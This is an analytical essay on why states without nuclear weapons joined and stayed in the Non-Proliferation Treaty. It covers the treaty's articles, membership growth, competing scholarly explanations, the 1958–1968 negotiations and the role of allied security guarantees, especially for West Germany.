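# Why states without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed in it

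## What the treaty asks of each side, and the explanations for accepting it

Most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Five members, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may keep the nuclear weapons they have. Every other member gives up the right to build or receive them and lets inspectors check its nuclear plants. Although the members without nuclear weapons carry most of the duties, nearly every government has joined, and political scientists still disagree about why.

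### Two classes of member

The official text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX.3 as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it first tested in 1964, but India, which first tested in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, by giving up its arsenal. Changing the definition would require an amendment, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states could block it, because Article VIII requires approval by a majority of all members that includes every nuclear-weapon state.

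Articles I and II are similar in form, but they require the non-nuclear-weapon states to give up nuclear weapons altogether and the five nuclear-weapon states only to give up sharing theirs. In Article I, the five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them. The five had little wish to share their weapons anyway. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), a history by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, traces their readiness to negotiate to a calculation that their own forces would lose value if many others acquired the same capability.

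Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which then applies safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, to all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation, although the Acronym Institute records that by 1985 four of them had volunteered some non-military facilities for safeguards. Article III also bars every member from exporting nuclear material, or the equipment to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material concerned. Because the export rule covers only that material, a state outside the treaty could accept inspectors at the one plant that used imported fuel and keep them out of the rest.

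The promises to the non-nuclear-weapon states are in Articles IV and VI. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all members to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article V also offered low-cost nuclear explosives for civil uses, an idea that later test-ban diplomacy made obsolete. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and names no specific weapons. The duty falls on "each of the Parties", so a non-nuclear-weapon state such as Botswana has the same obligation to negotiate as the United States. According to the Acronym Institute, most non-nuclear-weapon states had wanted far more in the negotiations of the 1960s.

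States without nuclear weapons had also wanted protection, but the treaty contains no promise to defend members or to refrain from attacking them with nuclear weapons. A separate United Nations Security Council resolution in June 1968 addressed only their defence, offering help to non-nuclear members under nuclear threat. This security assurance is much weaker than a security guarantee, in which an ally formally commits itself to a state's defence.

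Under Article X, a member may leave on three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. The member must describe the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests, but it alone decides whether events meet that standard. The article also required the members to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

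### Who joined, and who did not

The treaty had 46 members on the day it entered into force and 91 at the first review conference in May 1975, according to *THE NPT AT 50* (Kimball, 2018), a timeline from the Arms Control Association. The Acronym Institute gives 110 for 1980, 128 for 1985, 138 for 1990 and 187 for 2000. A British minister's answer to Parliament, recorded in Hansard, gives 129 for 1985 and adds that no state had yet withdrawn (*HC Deb 27 June 1985 vol 81 c473W*, 1985). Cuba, Timor-Leste, Montenegro and Palestine have joined since 2000, which makes 191 members with North Korea and 190 without it.

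The treaty's membership grew fastest in its first five years and again in the 1990s. Part of the growth in the 1990s came from about twenty new states formed when the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up.

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only members of the United Nations that have never signed the treaty. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no known interest in them. North Korea, which joined in 1985, is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, which it did on 10 January 2003, but the other members have never agreed on whether it has left. According to Ford in the *Fletcher Forum*, officials at treaty meetings compromised by keeping North Korea's nameplate behind the chair's desk, since displaying it would have implied that the country was still a member and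 throwing it away would have implied that its withdrawal was valid. Iran may also withdraw. On 12 November 2026 its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, though La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that the country remains a member for now.

### Most members gave up little

To explain why some 185 states renounced nuclear weapons, we should first ask how many of them could have had any. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's prospects, cites an earlier count of just over 30 states that ever explored the option. Nine of those states have weapons today. Even with this generous use of "explored", roughly five states in six never looked into it.

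According to Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, American policymakers and scholars of international relations usually say that states seek the bomb when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet any other way, and willingly do without it when they do not. Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* argues that states without a serious threat, or with a reliable protector, do not want nuclear weapons, and adds that weak states without a protector cannot get them.

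Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, turns compliance cost, meaning what a state gives up by accepting the treaty, into a small model. Two rivals each decide whether to arm. Let *z* stand for the intensity of their rivalry and *c* for the cost of building weapons. If neither arms, both get 0. If both arm, both get −*c*. If only one arms, it gets *z* − *c* and its rival gets −*z*. When *z* is larger than *c* this is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither had armed. Now let the superpowers offer a payment *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a sanction *d* for staying out. Leaving aside the risk of cheating, a state joins if

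*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

A state is better off without a bomb if its rivalry is worth less to it than the bomb's price, so it joins without being offered anything. Verdier puts Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the states that would have settled for much less than the treaty offered. States that gave up more by complying needed something extra, such as an alliance or a threat. Some would have given up so much that the superpowers did not think it worthwhile to bring them in. Of these, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stayed out for decades, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

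Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, argues that every state gives something up by legally renouncing nuclear weapons, because nobody can foresee the dangers of the distant future. This is a fair point about rich industrial states, which give up an option they might one day badly want. The right to withdraw only partly makes up for this, since a state that leaves after thirty years of inspections still has to build a bomb. The argument is much weaker for a state with no reactors, few engineers and friendly neighbours. About twenty members inherited their membership by succession, when a new government took over that of a former colonial power or a dissolved federation.

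The treaty's total of 190 parties is weak evidence for any one explanation, because every explanation correctly predicts that a state like Fiji would join. A better test is when, and on what terms, the few dozen states with a rival, a nuclear industry or an active interest in the bomb agreed to forgo it.

### Five explanations for the rest

Many of these states had a nuclear-armed ally. A state that can count on the American or Soviet arsenal has less need of its own, so security guarantees should make it easier to renounce nuclear weapons. Verdier explains the membership of the NATO countries and the Soviet bloc this way. But an ally that can offer protection can also threaten to withdraw it, so when a protected state joins, an outside observer may not be able to tell whether it joined because it felt secure or because it feared losing that protection.

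Diplomats most often explain membership by the treaty bargain, in which states gave up nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and progress on disarmament. These two promises need separate treatment, because a state can care a great deal about the technology and very little about disarmament. Article IV, which contains the promise of technology, had an obvious weakness at first as a reason to join, because non-members could also buy nuclear goods and faced lighter inspection. Verdier says that the United States and the Soviet Union, which dominated the fuel market until 1977, removed this difference by demanding full inspection from non-members too. The treaty's members as a group could not agree on such a condition at the 1980 review conference and adopted it only in 1985. Even then their advantage was not secure, since in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main club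 of nuclear exporters, agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which is outside the treaty.

Article VI, on disarmament, has caused more disputes than any other part of the treaty, and those disputes wrecked the review conferences of 1980 and 1990. Scheinman (2021) describes a lasting split between those who expect progress on arms control, such as a test ban in force, to affect other states' decisions about nuclear weapons and those who are less sure. The treaty gained 28 members between the two failed conferences, which supports the doubters, at least on joining. States may have joined in the hope of disarmament and been disappointed later, but then some of them should have left. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and its complaint was not the slow pace of disarmament talks.

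Regional reciprocity is the claim that a state joins because its rivals and neighbours do, or stays out because they do. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) argues more broadly that governments hesitate to give up nuclear weapons until they have reason to believe that others will comply too. Verdier's model leaves this out, since the inequality above is the same whether or not a rival has joined. But in 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could build a weapon quickly and had no desire to, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired one. This looks more like reciprocity, with Sweden wanting West Germany's signature from the treaty, than like Verdier's reading of it as a case where the treaty's own terms were enough. The mechanism is limited in India's case, because one of its rivals, China, may keep its weapons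 as a member.

A status norm leads states to join a treaty for the sake of their reputation. Once most states belong, membership becomes a mark of respectability and refusal begins to look suspicious. *Durable institution under fire?* borrows the term "norm cascade" for this process, in which each new member adds to the pressure on those still outside. Palestine's accession in 2015 is hard to explain in any other way, since it had no nuclear programme to renounce and a strong interest in acting as a state. Concern for status can also discourage states from joining. Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* describes the arrangement as a hierarchy among nations, and a proud government may not want to accept the lower rank.

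Another explanation is pressure from powerful states, or from suppliers who make fuel, reactors or credit conditional on membership. Pressure to join the treaty is different from pressure to stop a weapons programme. An article in War on the Rocks cites the American diplomacy that shut down undeclared programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s. But Taiwan had ratified the treaty in January 1970, so its case helps explain why members comply, but not why it joined. Supplier pressure also overlaps with the Article IV bargain, since a supplier can offer a reactor as a reward or threaten to withhold it. It counts as pressure when a state joins to keep supplies it already depends on, and as part of the bargain when the state joins to get technology it lacks.

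| Explanation | Who joins first | What moves the holdouts | What states ask for | What would make them leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compliance cost (the baseline) | Weak states and states without a rival | The end of a rivalry or of a weapons programme | Very little | A new threat, together with the means to build a weapon |
| Security guarantees | Allies of a nuclear-armed state | An offer of protection | Defence commitments, troops on their soil | An ally that withdraws or loses credibility |
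| Treaty bargain: Article IV | States that want nuclear power and lack the technology | Offers of reactors, fuel and training | Technology and technical aid | Suppliers that refuse members what they sell to outsiders |
| Treaty bargain: Article VI | States that care most about disarmament | Arms-control agreements between the nuclear powers | A test ban, deadlines, cuts in arsenals | A long stall in disarmament or a new arms race |
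| Regional reciprocity | Neighbours, in clusters | A rival's accession, or proof that it has disarmed | Inspection of the rival, a regional weapon-free zone | A rival that builds or tests a weapon |
| Status norm | States that value good standing, including new ones | Isolation as membership grows | Recognition and equal treatment | Membership that no longer brings respect |
| Pressure from powerful states and suppliers | States that depend on a patron or supplier | Threats to fuel, credit or aid | Exemptions and compensation | A patron that loses its leverage or its interest |

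Governments rarely give only one kind of reason for their decisions. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that the Paydari Front, a hardline Iranian faction, called for withdrawal in a statement on 24 October 2026. The faction complained of the division into haves and have-nots, a grievance about status, and argued that recent wars had shown Iran's need for a deterrent, a claim about security. The timing of a government's decision and what it insisted on in private are usually better evidence of its motives than its speeches.

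The list in the table is close to a recent one by Herzog, who sorts the scholarship into five camps: national security, international pressure, global norms, treaty-contingent benefits and domestic politics. The first covers both security guarantees and regional reciprocity, which are worth separating because an ally and a rival give a state different reasons to sign. Pressure and norms appear in both lists, and treaty-contingent benefits correspond to the treaty bargain in the table. Herzog also stresses that several causes may operate at once, and thinks that existing research has not yet settled which theory is right.

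The table has no row for domestic politics, meaning who holds power inside a state. A new government may want foreign trade more than its predecessor did, or the officers and scientists who favour a bomb may lose their influence. Such changes can decide when a state joins, but they often work by altering how much weight a government gives to allies, reactors or reputation, which the table already covers. Evidence that domestic politics matters in its own right would come from states that joined soon after a change of government, while their rivals, allies and suppliers all stayed the same.

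## 1958–1968: how the treaty was negotiated

In October 1958 Ireland proposed that the United Nations General Assembly set up a committee to study the dangers of nuclear weapons spreading to more states. The Assembly did not act on the proposal. In December 1961 it unanimously called for an international agreement on the subject, but serious negotiations began only in 1965. The United States and the Soviet Union spent most of the next two years arguing with each other and with their allies. Most of the states that would have to forgo nuclear weapons did not see an agreed text until August 1967.

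France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and then refused to take part in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. Its diplomats still followed the talks, and the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a confidential note of 3 April, records them in detail, going through the draft article by article. France disliked the treaty, so its judgements of the superpowers' motives need some caution, but it had little reason to mislead its own embassies about what each state had asked for.

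### Two drafts and the German question

The Cuban missile crisis and the talks on a nuclear test ban pushed nonproliferation aside until 1963. It returned to attention because the United States wanted a multilateral nuclear force, run jointly by several NATO allies, and because China tested a bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, while the United States worried more about how many other countries might follow China.

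The United States submitted a draft to the Geneva committee on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented its own at the United Nations on 24 September. They differed over what counts as proliferation. Under the American draft, proliferation meant only an increase in the number of states, or groups of states, that could fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear power's approval. The United States could therefore hand weapons to an allied force as long as it kept a veto over their use. A united Europe could even inherit the French or British arsenal, because that number would not rise. The Soviet draft banned every kind of transfer, so strictly that it might have covered the American weapons already in Europe.

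The deadlock lasted until the autumn of 1966, when the United States gave up the multilateral force. Hunt (2013) argues in his dissertation, *Into the Bargain*, that President Johnson gave up the force to get a treaty that might quiet opponents of the Vietnam War at home. The superpowers then agreed on the wording of Articles I and II, which cover the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons, and never let anyone change it.

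West Germany received the draft in January 1967 and objected at once. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it complained that a treaty obligation, which it would also owe to the Eastern bloc, would violate the principle of equal rights. In return, it also wanted a start on settling the German question. The United States instead gave it reassuring interpretations of the treaty. Under these, American weapons could stay in Europe under American control, a future European federation could have its own nuclear force, and the treaty would in effect lapse in wartime. The United States passed these interpretations to the Soviet Union, which did not respond. The other NATO governments did not share West Germany's military objections, and the West Germans gave way.

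### What the other states asked for

Bonn did better on inspection, because Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands took its side. These countries already accepted inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. The American draft would have put all their nuclear activities under IAEA inspection while exempting the nuclear-weapon states, which were their commercial competitors. They feared that inspection would be a cover for industrial espionage. The superpowers could not settle the matter in time, so they left Article III, the inspection article, blank in the draft they gave the Geneva committee on 24 August 1967. Six days later Sweden proposed inspection for every state, with or without nuclear weapons. The superpowers asked the committee not to discuss the article.

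In October the Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed on their own principles for inspection. To general surprise, the superpowers adopted a text based partly on these principles and presented it as a fait accompli on 18 January 1968. Inspectors would follow nuclear material, not the rest of the plant, and were not to hamper technical development. States could also negotiate with the IAEA as a group, which gave Euratom a way to keep its own inspectors. This was the largest change obtained by any states without nuclear weapons, and those states were rich allies of the United States.

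The non-aligned members of the Geneva committee cared little about Euratom. They wanted "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations", as a General Assembly resolution of November 1965 had put it, and for them this meant disarmament. India and Sweden proposed that the treaty bind states only if the nuclear powers disarmed. The superpowers refused. According to *Evaluating the NPT*, published by the policy website New Paradigms Forum, they feared that if disarmament and non-proliferation each had to wait for the other, neither would make progress. By 1965 at the latest, the negotiators understood that the treaty would contain no specific disarmament steps. The most the superpowers would accept was Article VI, which set no deadline.

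The Indian and Swedish proposals would have given the weaker side a sanction. Without one, a state unhappy with the pace of disarmament could do little except complain or leave, so the treaty's length mattered. The superpowers had wanted a permanent treaty. Italy and India, along with Japan from outside the committee, asked for a limited term and an easier way to amend the text. They got a 25-year term and a conference after five years to review how well the treaty was working, with further conferences at five-year intervals if a majority called for them. Amendment remained almost impossible. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs saw that states could use a review conference to show that the nuclear powers had neglected disarmament, and then cite that neglect as grounds for withdrawal under Article X, though no state has yet tried this.

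The early demands about peaceful technology were mostly defensive. West Germany and Italy had advanced civil nuclear industries and wanted a promise that the treaty would not hold them back. This promise became the right to peaceful nuclear energy affirmed in Article IV. Brazil and India went further and claimed the right to carry out their own peaceful nuclear explosions. The superpowers refused because a device for peaceful explosions is hard to tell from a bomb. They offered Article V instead, under which they would carry out the explosions themselves.

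Italy and some other governments also worried about who else would join. They asked that the treaty enter into force only after more than forty states had ratified it, including those most likely to build a bomb. Under this rule Italy would not have had to give up the nuclear option while equally capable countries kept theirs. The superpowers rejected the idea, so a government that wanted reciprocity had to delay its own ratification until similar countries had joined.

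### The General Assembly and the critics

The General Assembly began considering the treaty on 24 April 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union asked it to approve the text without changes, and a month of debate followed. A second note by the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (10 July 1968), records who objected and why.

India accepted the aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but called the draft insufficient and asked for a new study of the whole question. It held to its Geneva demands for binding disarmament, the right to peaceful explosions and a shorter commitment. It also bordered a nuclear-armed China and thought protection against nuclear attack should not depend on signing the treaty. Brazil and Argentina pointed out that the 1967 treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America seemed to let them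 build nuclear explosives for peaceful use, whereas the new treaty plainly did not. Algeria denounced the great powers for setting up a nuclear monopoly. France made a similar complaint, although it had its own bomb. Its foreign ministry wrote that the arrangement would "legalize discrimination between States" without disarming anyone, but its delegate told the Assembly that France would behave exactly as the treaty's members did.

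The largest group of objectors, almost all the states of sub-Saharan Africa, had a grievance unrelated to nuclear weapons. They were angry at the great powers' attitude to South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa ruled, and wanted to postpone the debate until after a conference of non-nuclear states later that year. They had no weapons programmes to give up, but they had some leverage because the superpowers wanted a nearly unanimous vote.

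On 31 May the superpowers amended the treaty, partly at Mexico's suggestion. They added to the preamble an intention to end the arms race "at the earliest possible date" and a reminder that the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force. They widened Article IV to cover equipment and materials as well as scientific and technical information, and mentioned the needs of developing regions. They also promised, in Article V, early talks on an international body for peaceful nuclear explosions. The French ministry called these concessions "more apparent than real" and thought they gave hesitant governments a pretext for yielding to heavy American and Soviet pressure. That judgement seems too harsh on Article IV, since the new wording gave developing countries something definite to ask for once they joined.

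The Assembly's political committee approved the text on 10 June by 92 votes to 4, with 22 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. Thirteen African states had come over to the American and Soviet side, and twelve abstained. Two days later the full Assembly approved the text with 95 votes in favour.

### Resolution 255

India and many other non-aligned states had wanted a promise of protection in return for giving up nuclear weapons. The superpowers had discussed two kinds of promise, one of which was a pledge not to attack. In early 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, suggested an article that would forbid the nuclear powers to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member that had none on its territory. The non-aligned states liked this, but the United States could not accept it, partly because it kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, which would have had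 no protection under the article. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Guarantees for non-nuclear-weapon States, Draft resolution of the Security Council* (1968), the Americans were ready to make a similar pledge with an exception for any state that joined an attack with a nuclear power's help. The Soviet Union refused to change Kosygin's wording. Both superpowers were willing to promise some restraint, but each wanted a version that suited its own alliance, so the non-nuclear states got no such pledge.

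The other kind of promise, to defend a member under nuclear threat, had less chance of being accepted. A senior Indian official told the French in the summer of 1967 that states like his hoped to benefit indirectly from the deterrent power of the existing nuclear forces. The Soviet Union offered to add a provision for the "punishment" of any nuclear aggressor, but the United States and Britain opposed it. Hunt adds that the Vietnam War made the United States less willing to consider such commitments.

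The three governments took the matter to the Security Council instead. *Resolution 255 (1968)*, adopted on 19 June, recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state, or the threat of one, would oblige the Council to act immediately under the Charter. It welcomed the intention of "certain States" to assist any non-nuclear member of the treaty in that position, and reaffirmed the right of self-defence.

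The resolution gave states almost nothing new. The Charter already provided for action on behalf of any victim of aggression, whatever the weapon and whether or not the victim had signed a treaty. The Council's permanent members kept their vetoes, so one with nuclear weapons could block action against itself. The United States planned to explain that its "immediate assistance" meant getting the Council to act quickly. The French diplomats concluded that the resolution conceded only that a nuclear attack would be urgent.

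Ten members of the UN Security Council voted for the resolution, none voted against, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. The Council's record lists China among those in favour, but the government in Taiwan then held China's seat. The government in Beijing, which had nuclear weapons, had protested that the resolution was aimed at it.

France was the only state that might have vetoed the resolution, and its diplomats considered doing so. They objected that it divided states into classes that the UN Charter does not recognize and put pressure on governments to sign the treaty. The foreign ministry's lawyers warned that nuclear-armed Council members could use it to justify preventive war. France abstained instead, because a veto would have defeated a project whose aim most non-nuclear states supported. A veto would also have forced France to say whether it would promise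 not to use its own bomb against those states, which it preferred to avoid.

India had expected the most from a guarantee and was openly disappointed. Algeria and Brazil, like India and France, had abstained on the treaty a week earlier, and a resolution that benefited only the treaty's members gave them little reason to change their position. Pakistan had not abstained on the treaty. It probably abstained on the resolution because of China, its main partner against India and the resolution's obvious target.

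### Collusion or bargain

Political scientists have tended to describe the result either as a grand bargain, which most states accepted because it served them, or as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers force the others to go without nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that each description is incomplete. Some states want a bomb more than anything the bargain offers, so only coercion will stop them. But coercion takes too many resources for the superpowers to have used it on everyone. The regime therefore works only if most states comply willingly, leaving few to coerce.

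Coercion also helps to explain why some states willingly go without nuclear weapons. In Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews by other scholars, Hal Brands stresses the theory's point that a state is more willing to forgo these weapons if it expects the great powers to stop others from getting them. Otherwise its restraint would leave it weaker than its rivals. Such coercion provides some of the reciprocity that Italy had sought in the rules on entry into force.

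The theory also explains why two enemies would cooperate. A superpower that puts pressure on its own ally may drive that ally away, and the other superpower can benefit from the quarrel. If both enforce the same rule, they share the burden and neither exploits the other. Coe and Vaynman trace this agreement to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, when France developed the bomb during a crisis in NATO and China developed it during a split with Moscow.

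The French notes support both parts of the theory, though they were not written to defend any theory. They describe strong American pressure on Latin America and quote Kosygin as saying that West Germany would sign "whether it liked it or not". They also say that most non-aligned states could not have built a bomb anyway and would benefit if their neighbours promised not to build one. But the collusion had limits, since the superpowers never agreed on a pledge not to attack non-nuclear members.

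Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and they report that the reactions fit the theory's predictions. They infer that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. The data are better evidence about enforcement than about willing membership. A state that joined promptly and kept the rules gave the superpowers nothing to react to, so the data cannot show whether it joined to get reactors, because of its neighbours or because it had nothing to lose.

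Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article in the same forum, thinks Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to the wider Cold War. He argues that the Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany mattered more than the quarrels with France and China, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could by then destroy the other and both needed a stable Europe. The French notes support his point about Germany, since they describe its renunciation of nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union's main objective. If Nuti is right, the agreement of 1968 is weaker evidence that the superpowers meant to work equally hard to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in the rest of the world.

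Dane Swango found in archival research that the negotiators had no shared understanding that nuclear assistance was being traded for restraint. The order of events fits his finding. West Germany and Italy first asked for protection against harm the treaty itself might do them, and the clause on equipment for developing regions came twelve days before the final vote, when the superpowers were looking for support. A writer for the Council of American Ambassadors calls the treaty bargain the foundation of the non-proliferation regime and complains that the nuclear powers never delivered their side of it on disarmament. Swango's finding counts against the technology part of this reading.

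Swango's finding means that the existence of Article IV is poor evidence that any state joined because of it. The bargain could still explain why states joined, since a government in 1970 could have ratified because it hoped for a reactor, whatever American diplomats had believed they were offering in 1967.

Hunt gives the smaller states a larger part than either reading does. He considers superpower cooperation necessary for the treaty but insufficient. States without nuclear weapons were able to write some of their preferences into the text because the superpowers' first attempts had failed, the superpowers needed wide consent to make the treaty legitimate, and Latin American governments were meanwhile negotiating a nuclear-free zone of their own. Contrary to the usual account, he also regards détente as more a result of these talks than their cause. *The Nuclear Club* likewise rejects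 the idea that the superpowers made the treaty alone, and criticises historians who neglect the importance of security guarantees.

In April 1968 the French ministry judged that the concessions left the structure of the treaty as Washington and Moscow wanted it. This is compatible with most of what Hunt says. The smaller states did not change the division of states into two classes or the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, but without their involvement the treaty would probably have had no expiry date.

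The first signatures also suggest that the text itself settled little. By 10 July 1968, nine days after the treaty opened, 62 states had signed. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs found none among them, apart from the three nuclear powers that sponsored the treaty, with the technical means to build a bomb soon. India and Brazil had publicly opposed the treaty, and Japan and Italy were waiting. West Germany wanted three things before committing itself: confirmation that a united Europe could have nuclear weapons, American nuclear protection that would outlast NATO, and an agreement with the IAEA that kept Euratom's inspectors in place. Only Washington could provide the first two.

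## 1968–1973: early members and states with a nuclear ally

Ireland, which had raised non-proliferation at the United Nations in 1958, signed and ratified the treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature. Mexico ratified in January 1969 and Senegal in December 1970. None of these countries had a weapons programme to give up or a neighbour likely to start one.

They did not gain much either. Verdier points out that joining gave them access to American fuel for the research reactors they had or were planning. This was of some use to Mexico but very little to Senegal, which had no reactor. Mexico had already renounced nuclear weapons in the Latin American treaty of 1967, so it gave up almost nothing more by joining. It had also helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American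 documents, shows that the United States tried to head off Mexico's amendments in the final debates and only partly succeeded. For Ireland, joining completed ten years of its own diplomacy. All of these states also benefited a little each time another government promised not to build a bomb.

Membership is harder to explain for states that had the money and engineers to build a bomb and an enemy that gave them a reason to. In 1968, most of these states had a nuclear-armed ally.

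### Protection, threats and bloc discipline

In the simplest account, an ally's protection removes a state's need for nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro develop this idea in *Nuclear Politics*, drawing on the history of more than two dozen nuclear programmes. They argue that a state wants a bomb only if the extra security is worth more than the programme costs. If an ally reliably covers all of the state's security interests, a bomb would add little security. But an ally's protection also makes it riskier for an enemy to attack the state's nuclear plants before the bomb is ready. The risk of proliferation is therefore greatest when a state only half trusts its ally, because the protection may be too weak to end the state's wish for a bomb but strong enough to deter an attack on its programme.

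*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber 2014) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. Bleek and Lorber concluded that security guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons.

Simple counts make American guarantees look less effective. Lanoszka (2018) reports in *Atomic Assurance* that about thirty states have at least considered a bomb since 1945, and that more than half of them were aligned with the United States. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count in which 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, including several with American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil. These figures probably understate how well guarantees worked, because the United States mostly protected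 states with dangerous enemies, which had the most reason to want a bomb. Still, they show that many protected states remained interested in nuclear weapons.

Lanoszka argues that written guarantees are usually vague, so allies judge them by the soldiers their protector keeps nearby, who would be in the fighting from the start. An ally that expects a large withdrawal begins to doubt the whole commitment, even if the nuclear part has not changed. It may then start a weapons programme, or acquire the technology for one in case it is needed later. Lanoszka used archives to study West Germany, Japan and South Korea in depth, and added shorter studies of Britain, France, Norway, Australia and Taiwan. His main conclusion is that an alliance is better at preventing interest in a bomb than at ending it. Dalton (2026) notes that some politicians and analysts in Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing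 bombs of their own.

Others think an ally restrains a state mainly by threatening to leave. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany from 1954 to 1969, Gerzhoy argues that a state in danger will want both its protector's guarantee and a bomb, because it can never be sure what the protector will do. To stop the state from building a bomb, the protector must threaten to abandon it and promise to stay if it complies. The threat works when the state depends heavily on the protector's forces. Debs and Monteiro would limit the argument to allies that are weak compared with their enemies, because a strong ally could finish its bomb even if the protector left. The protector has to offer a strong ally more protection instead.

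Lanoszka objects that if the fear of abandonment makes a state want a bomb, threatening to abandon it should make it want one more. Gerzhoy can reply that the promise of protection accompanying the threat removes the fear. But Miller, who admires Gerzhoy's article, says it does not specify how many troops, or what kind of consultation, would make the promise convincing. He also asks why client states start nuclear programmes at all if they can foresee the threat. He suggests that before the 1970s the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation, so West Germany may not have expected such harsh pressure.

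Allies in the Soviet bloc may have had no choice. By Lanoszka's count, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered acquiring a bomb by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance. That one was Romania, the least obedient member. Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany all ratified the treaty between June and October 1969.

The Soviet Union's smaller allies had their own reason to like the treaty, since they feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Lanoszka describes how the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected to early Soviet drafts that would have allowed NATO to share nuclear weapons, and how the Soviet leadership came to agree with him. So the smaller allies had some influence. But if fear of West Germany had been their only motive, it would have made sense to wait until West Germany had at least signed before ratifying.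 They ratified before it signed, which suggests that they timed ratification to suit the Soviet Union.

### West Germany: signature in 1969, membership in 1975

West Germany had perhaps the strongest protection the United States has ever given an ally. Miller lists a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and nuclear weapons that West German forces could physically reach under a NATO plan. West Germany was still interested in nuclear weapons. Miller thinks this is a serious problem for Debs and Monteiro's argument, since West Germany's only serious threat was the Soviet Union, which also threatened the United States.

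Lanoszka's emphasis on troops fits the events better. In 1956 American newspapers reported a plan for large troop cuts in Europe. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote to the American secretary of state that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". Soon afterwards West Germany joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons, which Charles de Gaulle cancelled when he returned to power in France in 1958. Status also mattered. In 1962 the State Department judged that the West Germans saw the spread of nuclear weapons more as a political problem than a strategic one, and that they disliked ranking below Britain and France.

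When the United States gave up the multilateral nuclear force in 1966, West Germany lost its best chance of a share in controlling NATO's weapons. It received a seat in the alliance's new Nuclear Planning Group, which could discuss nuclear policy but not decide it. It then tried to keep the treaty from taking away what it still had, above all the NATO stockpile. Under this arrangement, the Americans kept custody of the warheads, while the West Germans had the aircraft and missiles to deliver them in a war and trained to do so. In January 1967 West German diplomats asked which wording in the draft would keep these options open, according to an American record published by the National Security Archive (1967). The Americans answered that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. They did not want to advertise this, because the weapons were aimed at the Soviet bloc.

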